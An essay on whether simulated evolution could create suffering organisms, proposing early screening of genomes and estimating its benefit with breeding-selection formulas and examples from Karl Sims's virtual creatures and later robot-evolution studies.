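# Evaluating simulated organisms before they develop sentience-relevant capacities

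## Why simulated evolution might cause suffering, and the proposal to screen early

Simulated evolution is a way of finding good designs by computer. A program makes many random candidates, tests them, throws away those that do badly, and makes the next batch from slightly altered copies of those that did well. Engineers have used the method for decades on narrow problems such as antenna shape. Researchers in artificial life, the field that studies living systems by building them in software, hardware or chemistry, use it on simulated creatures.

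Simulated evolution would raise a moral problem if it were carried far enough to produce animals with complex nervous systems, because nearly all of those animals would be created only to be tested and rejected. One possible remedy is to evaluate candidates before they mature, or before they develop at all, and let only the promising ones continue.

### How simulated evolution works

For example, a program might evolve swimming creatures. It builds each creature from a *genome*, a heritable description such as a list of numbers for the lengths of its limbs and the strengths of the connections between its nerve cells. The whole organism, including its body, nervous system and behaviour, is the *phenotype*. The program measures each creature's fitness by how far it travels in a minute in simulated water. In the selection step, it might keep the 50 best swimmers out of 1,000 and delete the rest.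 It then copies the genomes of those 50, often mixing two parents, and makes small random changes (mutations) in the copies until it has 1,000 genomes again, which completes one generation. After 1,000 generations, the program has built and tested a million creatures, and the person running it may want only one of them.

Nobody has to understand swimming for this to work, which is the attraction. The cost is that almost everything the program makes is waste.

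How much a program can learn from a genome before building anything depends on how the genome describes the organism. In a *direct encoding*, the genome lists every part separately, so a worm with forty segments has forty entries, each giving one segment's length. An *indirect encoding* holds rules that produce many parts, such as "forty segments, each 3% shorter than the one in front". A *developmental encoding* is an indirect encoding whose rules apply over time. For example, a worm might start as one cell, divide until it has forty, and then turn the cells at its front end into nerve cells. A program can stop this process at an intermediate stage and examine the worm. Without those stages, the program can build the finished body from the genome in one step, so it can judge only the genome beforehand.

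### The moral worry

*Sentience* is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Philosophers generally treat it as sufficient for moral status, according to the survey *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025). The survey also discusses the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning that mass-producing artificial minds without being able to tell which of them suffer could cause a "suffering explosion". Nobody can observe sentience directly in an animal, let alone in a program, so people look for *sentience-relevant capacities*, which are features they treat as evidence of sentience, such as pain receptors connected to brain regions that integrate information. It is also hard to determine when in an animal's development those features start to count as evidence.

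Artificial-life researchers have long known that they might face this problem. Bedau and colleagues included ethical principles for artificial life in their 2000 list of the field's open problems, as *What Does Artificial Life Tell Us About Death?* (2009) recounts. In *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024) argued that artificial living systems, including software simulations, may under some conditions deserve the consideration people give to vertebrates or even to one another. They add that creators would not be excused from this duty because they made the systems, and may even owe them more, as parents owe more to their children and owners to their pets. The argument is conditional and does not imply that today's programs feel anything. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel can point to a precedent for extending protection on evidence of sentience alone, since the United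 Kingdom brought octopuses, crabs and their relatives under its animal welfare law after a scientific report concluded that they can feel pain.

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), intelligent life evolves inside a simulated universe called the Autoverse, and the book treats this as a fine thing to bring about. Egan says this is what he most regrets about the novel in *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers' questions that he put online in 2007. Some years after writing the book, he decided that anyone who really did this would have to be "utterly morally bankrupt", because getting from micro-organisms to intelligence that way would take billions of sentient creatures "living, struggling and dying along the way". He says the fact that our own ancestors went through the same thing gives us no right to inflict it on anyone else.

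Egan does not object to using evolutionary methods to produce specialised programs that do simple tasks, but he calls it an abomination to breed, assess and kill *sentient* programs by the million. Whether his objection applies therefore depends largely on when in its development a candidate becomes sentient, and whether it can be killed before then.

### How large the problem could be

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated how much computing it would take to rerun the evolution of nervous systems, to find out whether engineers could reach human-level AI that way. Suffering is not part of the calculation, but the result also gives a rough measure of how much nervous tissue such a project would simulate.

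It starts with insects. About 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time. Give each one as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, and the total is 10²⁴. Shulman and Bostrom add a factor of ten for copepods (tiny aquatic crustaceans), birds, mammals and the rest, which makes 10²⁵ neurons alive at once. They then suppose that the computer gets through a billion years of evolution in one year, so it has to run a billion times faster than life:

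computing speed needed = 10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × cost of one neuron

The main uncertainty is how much computing power it takes to simulate a neuron, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). A very simple neuron model takes about 1,000 FLOPS, and an electrically realistic one takes 1.2 million. A model that also divides the neuron into compartments takes 1,000 to 10,000 times more than that, while models that lump neurons together might need only a hundredth or a thousandth of the simple model's figure. Shulman and Bostrom put the resulting range at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. Their inputs support the top of this range but not quite the bottom, since even one FLOPS per neuron gives 10³⁴, though a difference of three orders of magnitude matters little in an estimate this rough.

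Japan's K computer, which they cite as the most powerful machine of the day, performed 10¹⁶ floating-point operations per second. They concluded that even another century of Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in computing power, would not close the gap.

A simulator wouldn't have to repeat every step of evolution, so that estimate doesn't settle the matter. Natural selection didn't specifically favor intelligence. Much of it went into things like the arms race between parasites and immune systems, which an engineer could skip. Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, such shortcuts could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A reduction of 25 would bring even their highest figure down to 10¹⁹ FLOPS, equivalent to a thousand K computers. The estimate is therefore good evidence that nobody could have simulated the whole history of animal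 life in 2012, but weak evidence about when somebody could evolve intelligent animals by a shorter route.

Drescher (2026), in *Welfare Biology and AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts potential experience instead of operations, using organism-seconds, each of which is one organism alive for one second. Drescher supposes that a future superintelligent AI, powered by solar collectors surrounding the sun, simulates the last 500 million years of evolution down to single neurons. With about 10²² animals alive at any moment, for 1.6 × 10¹⁶ seconds, a run comes to roughly 10³⁸ organism-seconds and would take about three weeks to compute. Because evolution depends so much on chance, the AI would learn little from one run, so Drescher also considers a million runs, or 10⁴⁴ organism-seconds.

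In the same calculation, Drescher estimates that the average animal lives about 10⁴ seconds, or just under three hours, because most young arthropods and nematodes (roundworms) die almost immediately. Dividing the total animal time by this lifespan gives roughly 10³⁴ lives per run.

Drescher rightly calls these numbers the high end. Nearly all the organisms are nematodes and arthropods, and the count gives a second of a nematode's life the same weight as a second of an ape's. If nematodes feel nothing, a large part of the total should be subtracted. The scenario also assumes an AI whose goal is to study evolution itself. An AI concerned only with the resulting civilisation might simulate a few thousand individuals in detail and the background in much less detail, so that most of the simulated animals would not be sentient.

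It is a further question whether any of these simulated organisms would be conscious. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, estimates a 60% or so chance that large-scale simulations with conscious minds will become feasible, provided technological progress does not halt in the next century. If they do, he estimates about a 60% chance that people will run them on a large scale deliberately and about a 40% chance that people will do so without believing the simulated minds are conscious (both could happen). These estimates are his own judgement and concern simulated societies, not simulated evolution. The second possibility still matters here, because people who think their creatures feel nothing will not make a special effort to spare them. They are more likely to adopt a remedy that also saves computing time than one that only costs money.

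### The proposal

Early screening is a remedy of that sort. It changes the order of events, so that most of the failing happens before there is an animal to do it:

1. Generate a large batch of genomes by copying, mixing and mutating the genomes of the last generation's winners.
2. Give each one an *early score*. This is a measurement of the genome, or of an immature stage grown from it, that predicts *mature fitness*: the score the organism would receive if the program grew it fully and tested it fully.
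3. Discard most of the batch on the strength of that score, and do it no later than a *cut-off stage*, the last point in development at which the rules allow a candidate to go.
4. Grow the remaining candidates to maturity.
5. Test them fully.
6. Breed from the best, and start again.

*Early screening* means steps 2 and 3, and the other steps are ordinary simulated evolution. If the cut-off stage falls before any sentience-relevant capacities appear, a program could discard 990 of 1,000 genomes and only ten animals would face the test. How many lives this saves in the end depends on how good the score is.

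No published work appears to set out this procedure in full as a way of preventing suffering, which is less surprising given how thin the related literature is. Harris and Anthis's review *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021) found that most writers ask whether artificial beings could or should receive moral consideration, and that only a small number discuss how to minimize their suffering. A related idea appears in *Averting suffering with sentience throttlers (proposal)*, an unfinished post, offered to anyone who wants it, that also reports finding no literature on its subject. It proposes limiting the sentience of AI workers that might suffer. Early screening would instead reduce the number of surviving animals without changing how sentient they are.

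Shulman and Bostrom also supply part of the proposal, although they arrive at it by considering efficiency. Two of the inefficiencies they list in natural selection would be easy for an engineer to avoid: it keeps producing mutations that have been reliably lethal, and it makes no use of statistical similarities in the effects of different mutations. A program that did use those similarities would give new genomes an early score based on how similar genomes had fared.

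Some of the proposal's limits would remain no matter how good the score became. It would not help the AI in Drescher's scenario, whose aim is to observe evolution, because discarding most of the organisms would change the process it is studying. Early screening is for someone who wants a product, such as one intelligent animal, and doesn't mind how it came about. The animals that pass the screen also still live and struggle, and most of them fail the full test. Egan would presumably object even if only ten animals went through this instead of a thousand.

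Developing the early score also requires growing many organisms to maturity and testing them to learn which early features go with high mature fitness. Some of these organisms must have poor early scores, because otherwise researchers couldn't identify false rejections, the candidates that would have done well but were screened out.

### What a fitness test has to include

The main difficulty is in step 2. Shulman and Bostrom observe that the fitness test is typically the part of an evolutionary algorithm that takes the most computation, and that a test for intelligence plausibly requires simulating brain development, learning and cognition. If they are right, the intelligence the simulator is selecting for does not yet exist at screening. A program can measure a swimmer's limbs more or less directly from its genome, but it may not be able to measure how well an animal reasons after a year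 of experience without simulating that year, which means growing the brain that screening was supposed to avoid growing.

The same two authors also think it plausible that an adequate test could take far fewer operations than simulating an animal's brain for its natural lifespan. They note that AI programs often develop in very abstract settings, such as simple games, and that an engineer could replace the haphazard challenges of life in the wild with a smooth series of increasingly hard intelligence tests.

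Evidence that tests can be short gives early screening only limited support, because it doesn't show that a genome or an embryo can stand in for the adult. If the subject needs a developed brain to take the test, even a short test means creating a creature that may already be sentient and giving it a brief life. Cutting a twenty-year life to one day removes more than 99.9% of the organism-seconds, which is a huge gain by Drescher's measure. But it doesn't reduce the number of animals that someone creates, tests and deletes, which was a large part of what appalled Egan. Early screening reduces that number, and it could be combined with short tests.

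The argument from brain development does not rule out a more modest screen for genomes with reliably lethal mutations. These genomes will fail any test, and a program may be able to identify them without growing anything. Identifying them is probably much easier than predicting which healthy genomes will produce exceptional intelligence, but discarding 99% of candidates requires a good deal of that prediction too.

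No one has yet evolved animals with complex nervous systems in a computer, so no one has tried screening them early. The evidence has to come from people who already evaluate things early, usually to save time or money, and later learn how those things develop. Programmers do this with virtual creatures, compact genomes for neural networks, partly tested robots, untrained networks, and robot bodies whose controllers have not yet adapted. Cattle breeders and fertility clinics test the DNA of embryos, toxicologists test fish embryos, and hatcheries test eggs.

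## How much early screening can save: a calculation

Decades ago, crop and livestock breeders worked out how much a population improves when they choose parents by an imperfect early sign of quality. A programmer could use the same arithmetic to estimate how much selecting by an early score would improve a population of simulated animals, and how many animals it would spare.

### One round of selection

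The basic formula has three terms:

gain in mature fitness = i × r × σ

The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of mature fitness, which measures how much candidates differ. If swimmers cover 10 metres on average and about two thirds of them cover between 8 and 12, σ is 2 metres.

The middle term, r, is the correlation between early score and mature fitness across all candidates. It is 0 if the score carries no information and 1 if it predicts fitness perfectly.

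The first term, i, is the *selection intensity*, the number of standard deviations by which the selected group's average score exceeds the population average. It depends on p, the share the breeder keeps. For normally distributed scores (a bell curve), Mackay's manual for plant breeders, *Selection intensity* (2020), gives the formula i = φ(x)/p, where x is the cut-off score and φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at that point. Keeping the best 10% gives an intensity of 1.755, and keeping the best 1% gives 2.665.

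The formula holds if early score and mature fitness are both normally distributed and linearly related. A candidate whose score is z standard deviations above average then has an expected fitness r × z standard deviations above average. With r = 0.3, a score two standard deviations above average predicts a fitness only 0.6 standard deviations above average. The selected group's average z is i, so its average fitness is i × r standard deviations above the population's.

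Stricter selection has diminishing returns. According to Mackay, keeping the best 10% of candidates instead of the best 20% raises the selection intensity by a quarter, but keeping one in a million instead of two in a million raises it by only 3%. A program therefore can't make up for a poor early score just by generating more genomes.

### Selecting again at maturity

The full test of the survivors is a second selection, and the total gain is the sum of the two:

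total gain = (i₁ × r × σ) + (i₂ × σ′)

Here i₁ and i₂ are the intensities of the two selections, and σ′ is the standard deviation of mature fitness among the candidates that passed the screen. The second term has no r because the full test measures mature fitness itself. *Modeling of genetic gain for single traits from marker-assisted seedling selection* calculates its total the same way for crop seedlings, using the variation left after the first selection to calculate the second part.

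That leftover variation is smaller than the original, because the screen has removed everything with a low score. *Response to genomic selection* gives the share of the variance in the score that selection removes as k = i(i − x), usually between 0.7 and 0.9 in breeding. Only a fraction r² of the variance in mature fitness goes with the early score, so:

σ′ = σ × √(1 − r²k)

This calculation is slightly simplified, because the survivors of a harsh screen no longer follow an exact bell curve. The statistician William Cochran published a formula in 1951 that accounts for this, and breeders still use it. At low correlations it gives nearly the same result.

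### A worked example

Suppose a program generates 10,000 genomes, keeps the 100 with the best early scores, grows those to maturity and breeds from the best 10. The correlation is 0.3.

1. For the best 100 of 10,000, Mackay gives an intensity of 2.664. The screen therefore adds 2.664 × 0.3 = 0.80 standard deviations.
2. The cut-off for the top 1% is 2.326, so k = 2.665 × (2.665 − 2.326) = 0.90. The survivors' standard deviation is √(1 − 0.09 × 0.90), or 0.96 of the original.
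3. For the best 10 of 100, the intensity is 1.732. The second selection adds 1.732 × 0.96 = 1.66.
4. The total is 2.46 standard deviations.

Two thirds of the gain comes from the ordinary test at the end, which the program would have run anyway. The screen also throws away most of the best candidates. Of the 100 genomes that would have had the highest mature fitness, only five or six get through, and the others are false rejections. (Even at r = 0.8, only about 37 get through.)

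To do equally well, a program without screening would have to grow enough animals to reach a selection intensity of 2.46. In the conversion table of *Appendix*, from the Dutch agricultural education site Groen Kennisnet, that corresponds to keeping 1.8% of the animals. Ten parents are 1.8% of 556 animals, and Mackay's correction for small groups raises that total to about 580.

The program discarded 99% of its candidates and reduced the number of mature lives by a factor of 5.8. The 99% figure overstates how much suffering the program prevented, because the same progress without screening would not have required growing those 9,900 animals. The fair comparison is between the number of mature lives each method uses for the same amount of progress.

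The same calculation for other correlations gives these rounded results:

| Correlation r | Gain from screen | Gain from mature test | Total gain | Mature lives for the same gain without screening | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 1.72 | 1.99 | 180 | 1.8-fold |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 1.66 | 2.46 | 580 | 5.8-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.52 | 2.86 | 1,900 | 19-fold |
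| 0.8 | 2.13 | 1.13 | 3.26 | 7,000 | 70-fold |

All five programs discard the same 99%. If the score were perfect, the saving would be a hundredfold, because the ten best survivors would be the ten best of all 10,000.

### More generations instead of more animals

These savings assume that the program without screening has to make the same progress in the same number of generations. That is inefficient, because it means growing thousands of animals to raise selection intensity slightly in one round. Mackay warns breeders against this. In one of the manual's examples, keeping the best 20% every year beats keeping the best 1% every two years, with a tenth as many plants to test each year.

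A programmer with enough time could spare animals without a screen by growing only 100 per generation, gaining 1.73 standard deviations each time, and running more generations. Matching the screened program at r = 0.3 would take 2.46 ÷ 1.73 = 1.4 times as many generations, and so 1.4 times as many mature lives. At r = 0.8 the factor is 1.9, so the saving from screening is less than twofold in this comparison, rather than seventyfold.

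Screening helps more if both programs mature fewer animals. Suppose each matures 20 per generation and breeds from the best 10. The program without screening gains about 0.77 standard deviations per generation. The program that screens 10,000 genomes to choose its 20 gains about 1.7 at r = 0.3 and 3.0 at r = 0.8. For the same progress, it therefore needs roughly half as many animals at r = 0.3 and a quarter as many at r = 0.8.

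The right comparison depends on what is scarce. A computer can run many animals side by side, but it can't start a generation before the last one has finished. If each animal needs a simulated year of experience before its test, extra generations may take too long, and then the larger savings apply. If generations are quick, a weak score saves perhaps a third to a half of the lives, which is still worthwhile but far less than 99%.

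Plant breeding shows how easily the benefit of an accurate screen can be confused with the benefit of a shorter cycle. In *Optimum breeding strategies using genomic and phenotypic selection* (2021), Marulanda, Mi and colleagues used Cochran's formula to compare two ways of breeding hybrid wheat on the same budget. The conventional scheme put 507 lines into a first round of field trials and 35 into a second. The other scored 663 lines from their DNA, put about 124 into a single round of trials, and finished sooner. Even when the DNA score had an accuracy of only 0.3, the second scheme made about 31% more progress per year. Extrapolating from their results, they also found that it would do better even if the score had no accuracy, so part of its advantage came from the shorter cycle.

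In this model, wheat breeders did best by spending what the DNA screen saved on testing each surviving line at ten locations instead of five. A programmer with a fixed amount of computing time would have the same incentive to use the savings for more evolution. If they did, early screening would produce better simulated animals without reducing how many suffer.

### Why the correlation falls during a run

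If an early score has a correlation of 0.3 with mature fitness at first, that correlation will probably weaken, partly because selection makes candidates more alike. Among the 100 survivors in the example, it is only about 0.10, because their scores are all high and the small differences between them predict little. Their offspring regain some variety through mutation and mixing, but usually not all of it.

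Breeders call the resulting loss of genetic variation the Bulmer effect. *Emerging issues in genomic selection* (Misztal, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) reports that this effect reduces the response to selection by 22% to 27%. The paper also describes a French breed of dairy sheep whose females lost about 13% of their genetic variance over 30 years, mostly to the Bulmer effect and the rest to inbreeding.

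How much accuracy the score loses depends on where its information comes from. Gorjanc, Bijma and Hickey (2015), in *Reliability of pedigree-based and genomic evaluations in selected populations*, simulated 25 generations of livestock, with parents chosen either at random or on their estimated genetic merit. In the selected populations, the usual measure of reliability substantially overstated how well the estimates ranked new candidates, and the problem was worst for estimates based on pedigree alone. The breeder has already used pedigree information to choose the parents, so every candidate comes from a good family, and a pedigree can't distinguish between siblings. A program that scored new genomes by how their relatives had fared would have the same problem, so it needs to use the differences within families.

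The conditions for success also change. If the mature test gets harder as the animals improve, a score fitted to last month's test predicts success on a version that is no longer used. A mutation's effect also depends on the animal's other genes and can change as they do. For example, a mutation that lengthens a limb may help a creature with weak muscles and hinder one with strong muscles. Misztal and colleagues warn that fast selection may speed up such changes and make old data less useful.

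The most troublesome reason is that lineages evolve to pass the screen. At r = 0.3, mature fitness accounts for only 9% of the variance in early scores. The other 91% comes from features that raise or lower the score without affecting how the adult performs. To the extent that those features are heritable, the screen selects for them just as strongly. Suppose a program scores embryos by how many nerve cells they have, because embryos with more nerve cells usually become better swimmers. A mutation that adds nerve cells will then spread even if it does nothing for swimming. The mature test will remove it only if the extra cells do some harm.

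The remedy is to keep refitting the score. *Testing strategies for genomic selection in aquaculture breeding programs* simulated fish breeding and found that selection hardly reduced accuracy when breeders re-estimated the effects of their genetic markers every generation. In earlier work that it cites for contrast, the estimates were never updated and accuracy fell rapidly. But getting the new data required testing 30 siblings per family, and refitting a score for simulated animals would likewise require running more of them to maturity.

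### The cost of checking the score

A programmer also needs those lives to find out what r is. Among the animals that pass the screen, the correlation is 0.10 when the true figure is 0.3. A standard correction exists, but the survivors' scores vary so little that it would take roughly ten times as many animals to estimate r as precisely as a random sample would. The correction also assumes that the relationship stays linear at low scores, which nobody has checked. Misztal and colleagues describe a related problem in livestock. In simulations, some estimates of genetic variation were strongly biased when breeders had DNA from only the best animals.

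So some low scorers have to mature. A random sample of 100 is enough to estimate a true correlation of 0.3 to within about 0.18, and getting within 0.1 takes about 320. Growing an extra 100 every generation would double the number of mature lives and cut the saving in the example from 5.8-fold to 2.9-fold. If the programmer could simply have run more generations, the saving was only 1.4-fold, and the checks would add more mature lives than the screen avoids. Checking 320 animals every tenth generation is more reasonable and leaves savings of about 4.4-fold and 1.1-fold, respectively.

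Estimating r by maturing the worst scorers takes far fewer organisms, because they differ so much from the survivors. Adding only the bottom 20 would estimate r to within about 0.09 if the straight-line relationship holds. If it doesn't, the estimate could be badly misleading. For example, a score that detects only lethal mutations would look excellent in this check but wouldn't help find the best of the healthy genomes.

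Counting false rejections directly is hardest of all because they are rare. In the example, fewer than 1% of the discarded genomes would have ranked among the best 100. To find 25 of these, enough for a rough estimate of how often they occur, a programmer would have to grow about 2,600 animals from discarded genomes. Even on the generous comparison, the screen would take more than five generations to save that many lives.

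### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that early scores and fitness are normally distributed, but in simulated evolution they often aren't, because many mutations are fatal. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 genomes are doomed, and the score identifies all of them but can't rank the rest. To get 100 healthy animals, a program without screening would have to start 1,000, while one with screening would start only 100. This tenfold saving has little to do with r. The assumption also fails if progress depends on rare genomes that are far better than a normal distribution would allow. Wrongly rejecting one of these may lose the program more than all its ordinary gains, a particular risk if the exceptional genome looks odd at an early stage.

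The example also leaves out luck. A full test score reflects both genes and luck, but offspring inherit only the genes. If half the variation in mature scores is luck, a score read from the genome becomes more valuable, because everything it predicts is heritable. At r = 0.3, matching the heritable gain in one generation without screening would take about 4,300 mature lives instead of 580. Testing each genome repeatedly would reduce the effect of luck, but in a simulation every repeat may be another life. Livestock breeders accept the extra lives. In the simulations in *A Strategy To Exploit Surrogate Sire Technology in Livestock Breeding Programs*, the best use of 14,000 offspring was to test 112 candidates with 125 offspring each.

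The number of lives is a reasonable measure of suffering only if the lives are about equally long. Animals that pass a screen may live longer than average. If they live twice as long, the 5.8-fold saving in lives is a 2.9-fold saving in organism-seconds, the unit Drescher used. The 9,900 rejects may also live for a while before they are discarded. If each develops for 1% of a normal lifespan, together they add the equivalent of 99 full lives, which on its own would also cut the saving to about 2.9-fold. This second reduction applies only if sentience begins before the cut-off stage.

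Finally, some lives contain more suffering than others. If the least fit animals suffer most, because they starve or can't move properly, then a screen that removes them prevents more suffering than it would if all lives were equally bad. If fitness means intelligence and more intelligent animals suffer more, the screen prevents less. A screen that only catches lethal defects would mostly remove animals that would have died young, and how much suffering that prevents depends on how painful their short lives would have been.

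## Karl Sims's virtual creatures: rejecting bodies before they move

*Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) shows the best-known simulated creatures, which are made of blocks, swimming, walking, jumping, following a light and competing for a green cube. Their bodies and movements evolved rather than being designed. Karl Sims's program grew each creature from its genome and checked its body before testing what it could do. This is the earliest well-known example of early screening on simulated animals.

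### From graph to body

The genome is a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way connections. Each node describes one kind of body part: its dimensions, the joint that attaches it to its parent, how far that joint can bend, and the neurons inside. Each connection adds another part and specifies its position, angle, relative size, and whether it is mirrored. A connection can lead back to the node it came from, in which case the node's recursive limit sets how many times the program repeats the part.

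Suppose a genome has only two nodes, "segment" and "leg". The segment node has a recursive limit of three. One of its connections leads back to itself, and two lead to the leg node, one of them mirrored. The body grows like this:

1. The program starts at the segment node and builds the front segment.
2. It follows the two leg connections and attaches a left leg and a right leg.
3. It follows the connection from the segment node to itself and attaches a second segment behind the first, at 90% of the size.
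4. The second segment has the same connections, so it gets two legs and a third segment.
5. The third segment gets two legs as well. The recursive limit stops the program from adding a fourth.

The program has built nine parts from two nodes, and it builds the nervous system in the same way. Each node contains a smaller graph of neurons, which the program copies every time it copies the part. If the leg node has one neuron that sends a rhythmic signal to the leg's joint, the creature has six of these neurons and six moving legs. Neurons in neighbouring parts can connect to each other, and a central group of neurons, which the program copies only once, can coordinate the whole body.

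Because the encoding is indirect, a small mutation can change the body a lot. For example, raising the recursive limit from three to four adds a segment and two legs. The program therefore has to trace the whole graph to count the parts a body will have, but it doesn't have to simulate any movement.

Although Sims called this process developmental, the creature's body and brain are complete before it enters the simulated world, so there is no embryo to examine.

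### The checks

Sims's program rejected any creature with more than a set number of parts, though he doesn't give the number. It also checked for overlapping parts, since a random graph can easily put two legs in the same place. The program ran a short simulation that tried to push overlapping parts away from each other, and it rejected bodies whose parts still overlapped afterward. It allowed overlap between parts that were joined to each other. Rejected creatures received a fitness of zero and left no offspring.

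A body with two legs stuck inside each other is impossible as a solid object, and the program couldn't have simulated it properly. That matters because Sims found that evolving creatures will exploit any error in the physics that gives them free energy. But the limit on parts can reject good candidates as easily as bad ones, since a body with too many parts might be an excellent swimmer. The limit was probably there to save time, since Ray (2000), in *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets*, reports Sims's comment that simulating the physics took more than 95% of the computing time.

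At this point each creature already had its whole nervous system. In the version where creatures competed for the cube, the program switched their nervous systems on only when the contest began, so a rejected creature's brain never ran. This is close to an ideal stage for rejecting creatures if the aim is to avoid suffering. There would be no such convenient stage for a simulated animal whose brain had to be active to develop.

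Sims's program also estimated each creature's fitness at intervals during its test, and ended the test early if the creature wasn't moving or was doing somewhat worse than the weakest survivors so far. This saved computing time, but the creature was already running by then. In the cube contests, the program also gave zero fitness to the few creatures whose simulations were slowest to finish, so that processors wouldn't sit idle, which meant a creature could fail partly because it was complicated.

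A typical population was 300 creatures, of which the best fifth survived each generation, and runs lasted 50 to 100 generations. A run of 100 generations took about three hours on a 32-processor Connection Machine CM-5, a parallel computer. With 240 new creatures in each generation after the first, that run would produce about 24,000 creatures. If each were tested once for ten simulated seconds, their lives would total about 67 simulated hours.

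Sims does not report what share of creatures the checks rejected. The only hint is that his program was set to generate more random creatures if fewer than 60 of the first 300 scored above zero. But a sound body that didn't move would presumably also have scored zero, so we can infer little from this about the checks.

### Sound bodies that behave differently

Two copies of the nine-part creature could differ only in the signals their neurons send. A rhythmic signal would keep the legs stroking, while a constant signal would make them swing as far as their joints allow and stop. Because the bodies are identical, either both copies would pass Sims's checks or both would fail. Like the screen for doomed genomes in the earlier calculation, these checks can't rank the candidates that pass.

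Taylor and Massey (2001), in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, describe rebuilding Sims's system on ordinary PCs with commercial physics software. They generally used the same population size and number of generations as Sims, and a run took four to eight hours on one machine. They set a maximum of four to ten parts per body, depending on the run. Even with a maximum of ten, the mutation that gives the nine-part creature a fourth segment would be fatal.

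They also had the program discard, before testing, any creature with no neurons connected to its joints, since it could not move. This is a better early check than a limit on parts because it rejects only creatures that are certain to fail. But it does not test whether a connected joint will move usefully.

Many of Taylor and Massey's swimmers pushed once and then drifted to a halt. This was enough to beat most of the random creatures in the first generations, so the one-push swimmers bred, and the population often got stuck because no easy mutation led to repeated strokes. Other creatures started out folded and then unfolded in one direction, which moved their centre of mass and earned them a good score. Tests lasted from 10 to 50 simulated seconds, but whatever the length, the researchers could never be sure that a creature would keep moving afterwards. Inspecting a creature's body before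 it moves will leave even more doubt about this.

Some bodies passed the checks but flew apart during the test, because their movements involved forces too great for the physics software and errors built up. The program had to detect this and stop the test. It also ended the test early for any creature that hadn't moved a third of the way through, or that by halfway had covered less than a fifth of the distance that the weakest creature kept from the previous generation had covered in its full test.

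Whether exploding is a defect depends on what the breeder wants. Ray, who used the same physics software and chose parents by eye, deliberately bred some creatures whose parts flew apart, as long as the parts always came back together. An automatic check for explosions would have rejected these creatures.

Taylor and Massey mention that symmetry might help rank sound candidates. In a study of crawling creatures, Josh Bongard and Chandana Paul found that the more symmetrical ones tended to move more efficiently. A program can measure symmetry before a creature moves, so symmetry could serve as an early score. Its usefulness would depend on how strongly it correlates with efficiency, which Taylor and Massey do not report in their review.

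### Testing half a million viable creatures

Miconi and Channon also rebuilt Sims's system in *A virtual creatures model for studies in artificial evolution*. They thought Taylor and Massey's creatures compared poorly with Sims's, though they judged by eye and admit that this is partly subjective. They also complain that Sims left out crucial details, so rerunning his experiment is unlikely to reveal exactly how many bodies he rejected.

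Their program rejected offspring with more than 11 limbs, or with two limbs that intersected without being neighbours, and kept producing replacements until one passed. Each of their 15 runs tested 500,000 offspring that had passed this check, for up to 100 simulated seconds each. Even so, most runs began with a period in which no creature could travel, because their limbs turned until the joints reached their limits and then stopped. One run never produced anything more interesting.

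Whether a program replaces rejected candidates also affects how many creatures a check spares. In Sims's program, a rejected creature used up a place in the generation, so more rejections meant fewer tests. Miconi and Channon's program ran the same number of tests per cycle however many offspring the check rejected. The same is true of the program in *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots* (2026), which limits robots to 20 modules and tries another mutation whenever one would exceed that limit. When rejected candidates are replaced, a check spares creatures only if the run reaches its goal sooner and the programmer then stops it.

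### Body checks in 2026

Researchers still check bodies before simulating them. In *When Search Becomes Memory* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a robot is a small grid of cells, each empty, rigid, soft or an actuator (a cell that expands and contracts). The program checks that the cells have legal types, that the non-empty ones form a single piece and that at least one is an actuator. It repairs simple faults and replaces bodies it can't repair. The check takes little computation, whereas testing a body means training its controller for 512,000 simulation steps.

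This check ranks bodies no better than Sims's did. In one run on a carrying task, the best score rose from 2.92 to 7.14, and the bodies with those two scores were both viable. To do better, Wang and colleagues had a language model record which structures had succeeded or failed in earlier tests and use these notes to propose new bodies. This resembles Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion that an engineer could exploit similarities between mutations. Across seven tasks, the program matched the final result of a standard evolutionary search after testing about a third fewer bodies on average. The reduction ranged from 12% on a balancing task to 64% on the carrying task. These figures are rough because each task had only three runs, and some of the benefit may have come from what the language model had learned about structures in training.

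A much stricter body check did not improve results. *PĀŅINI* (Debnath and Choudhury, 2026) describes a program that designs legged robots and rejects them before simulation if they fail any of five geometric requirements: reach, ground clearance, mass, the area their feet enclose, and the distance between the tips of their legs. Only 6.8% of 500 random genomes passed. Searches with and without the check could each simulate 40 bodies, and rejects did not count toward that limit. Robots were scored by how far they travelled under a fixed rhythmic control signal. Over 24 runs, the best robots scored 0.334 on average with the check and 0.339 without it.

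A check that discards 93% of random candidates saved no simulated lives here by the measure used in the earlier calculation, because the search did equally well without it with the same 40 bodies. Results varied a lot between runs, so a modest benefit or harm could have gone unnoticed.

Debnath and Choudhury also simulated the bodies that their check rejected, which neither Sims nor the two groups that rebuilt his system report doing. They took 200 random bodies under each of two sets of requirements. The check rejected 27 under the looser set and 180 under the stricter one, but all 400 bodies ran in the simulator without a failure. The requirements described what the designers wanted, not whether a body could work. Passing them did not guarantee movement either. In a separate test of 400 structurally valid bodies that the program made by mutation, 30 moved less than two centimetres.

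The check is still useful if the requirements matter in themselves. Without it, the program had to try an average of 11.8 random bodies to find one that met them, or 124 for the hardest requirements tested, whereas with the check it had to simulate only the one that passed. Someone who wanted a simulated animal below a certain weight, for example, could use the check to get one without simulating the heavier ones.

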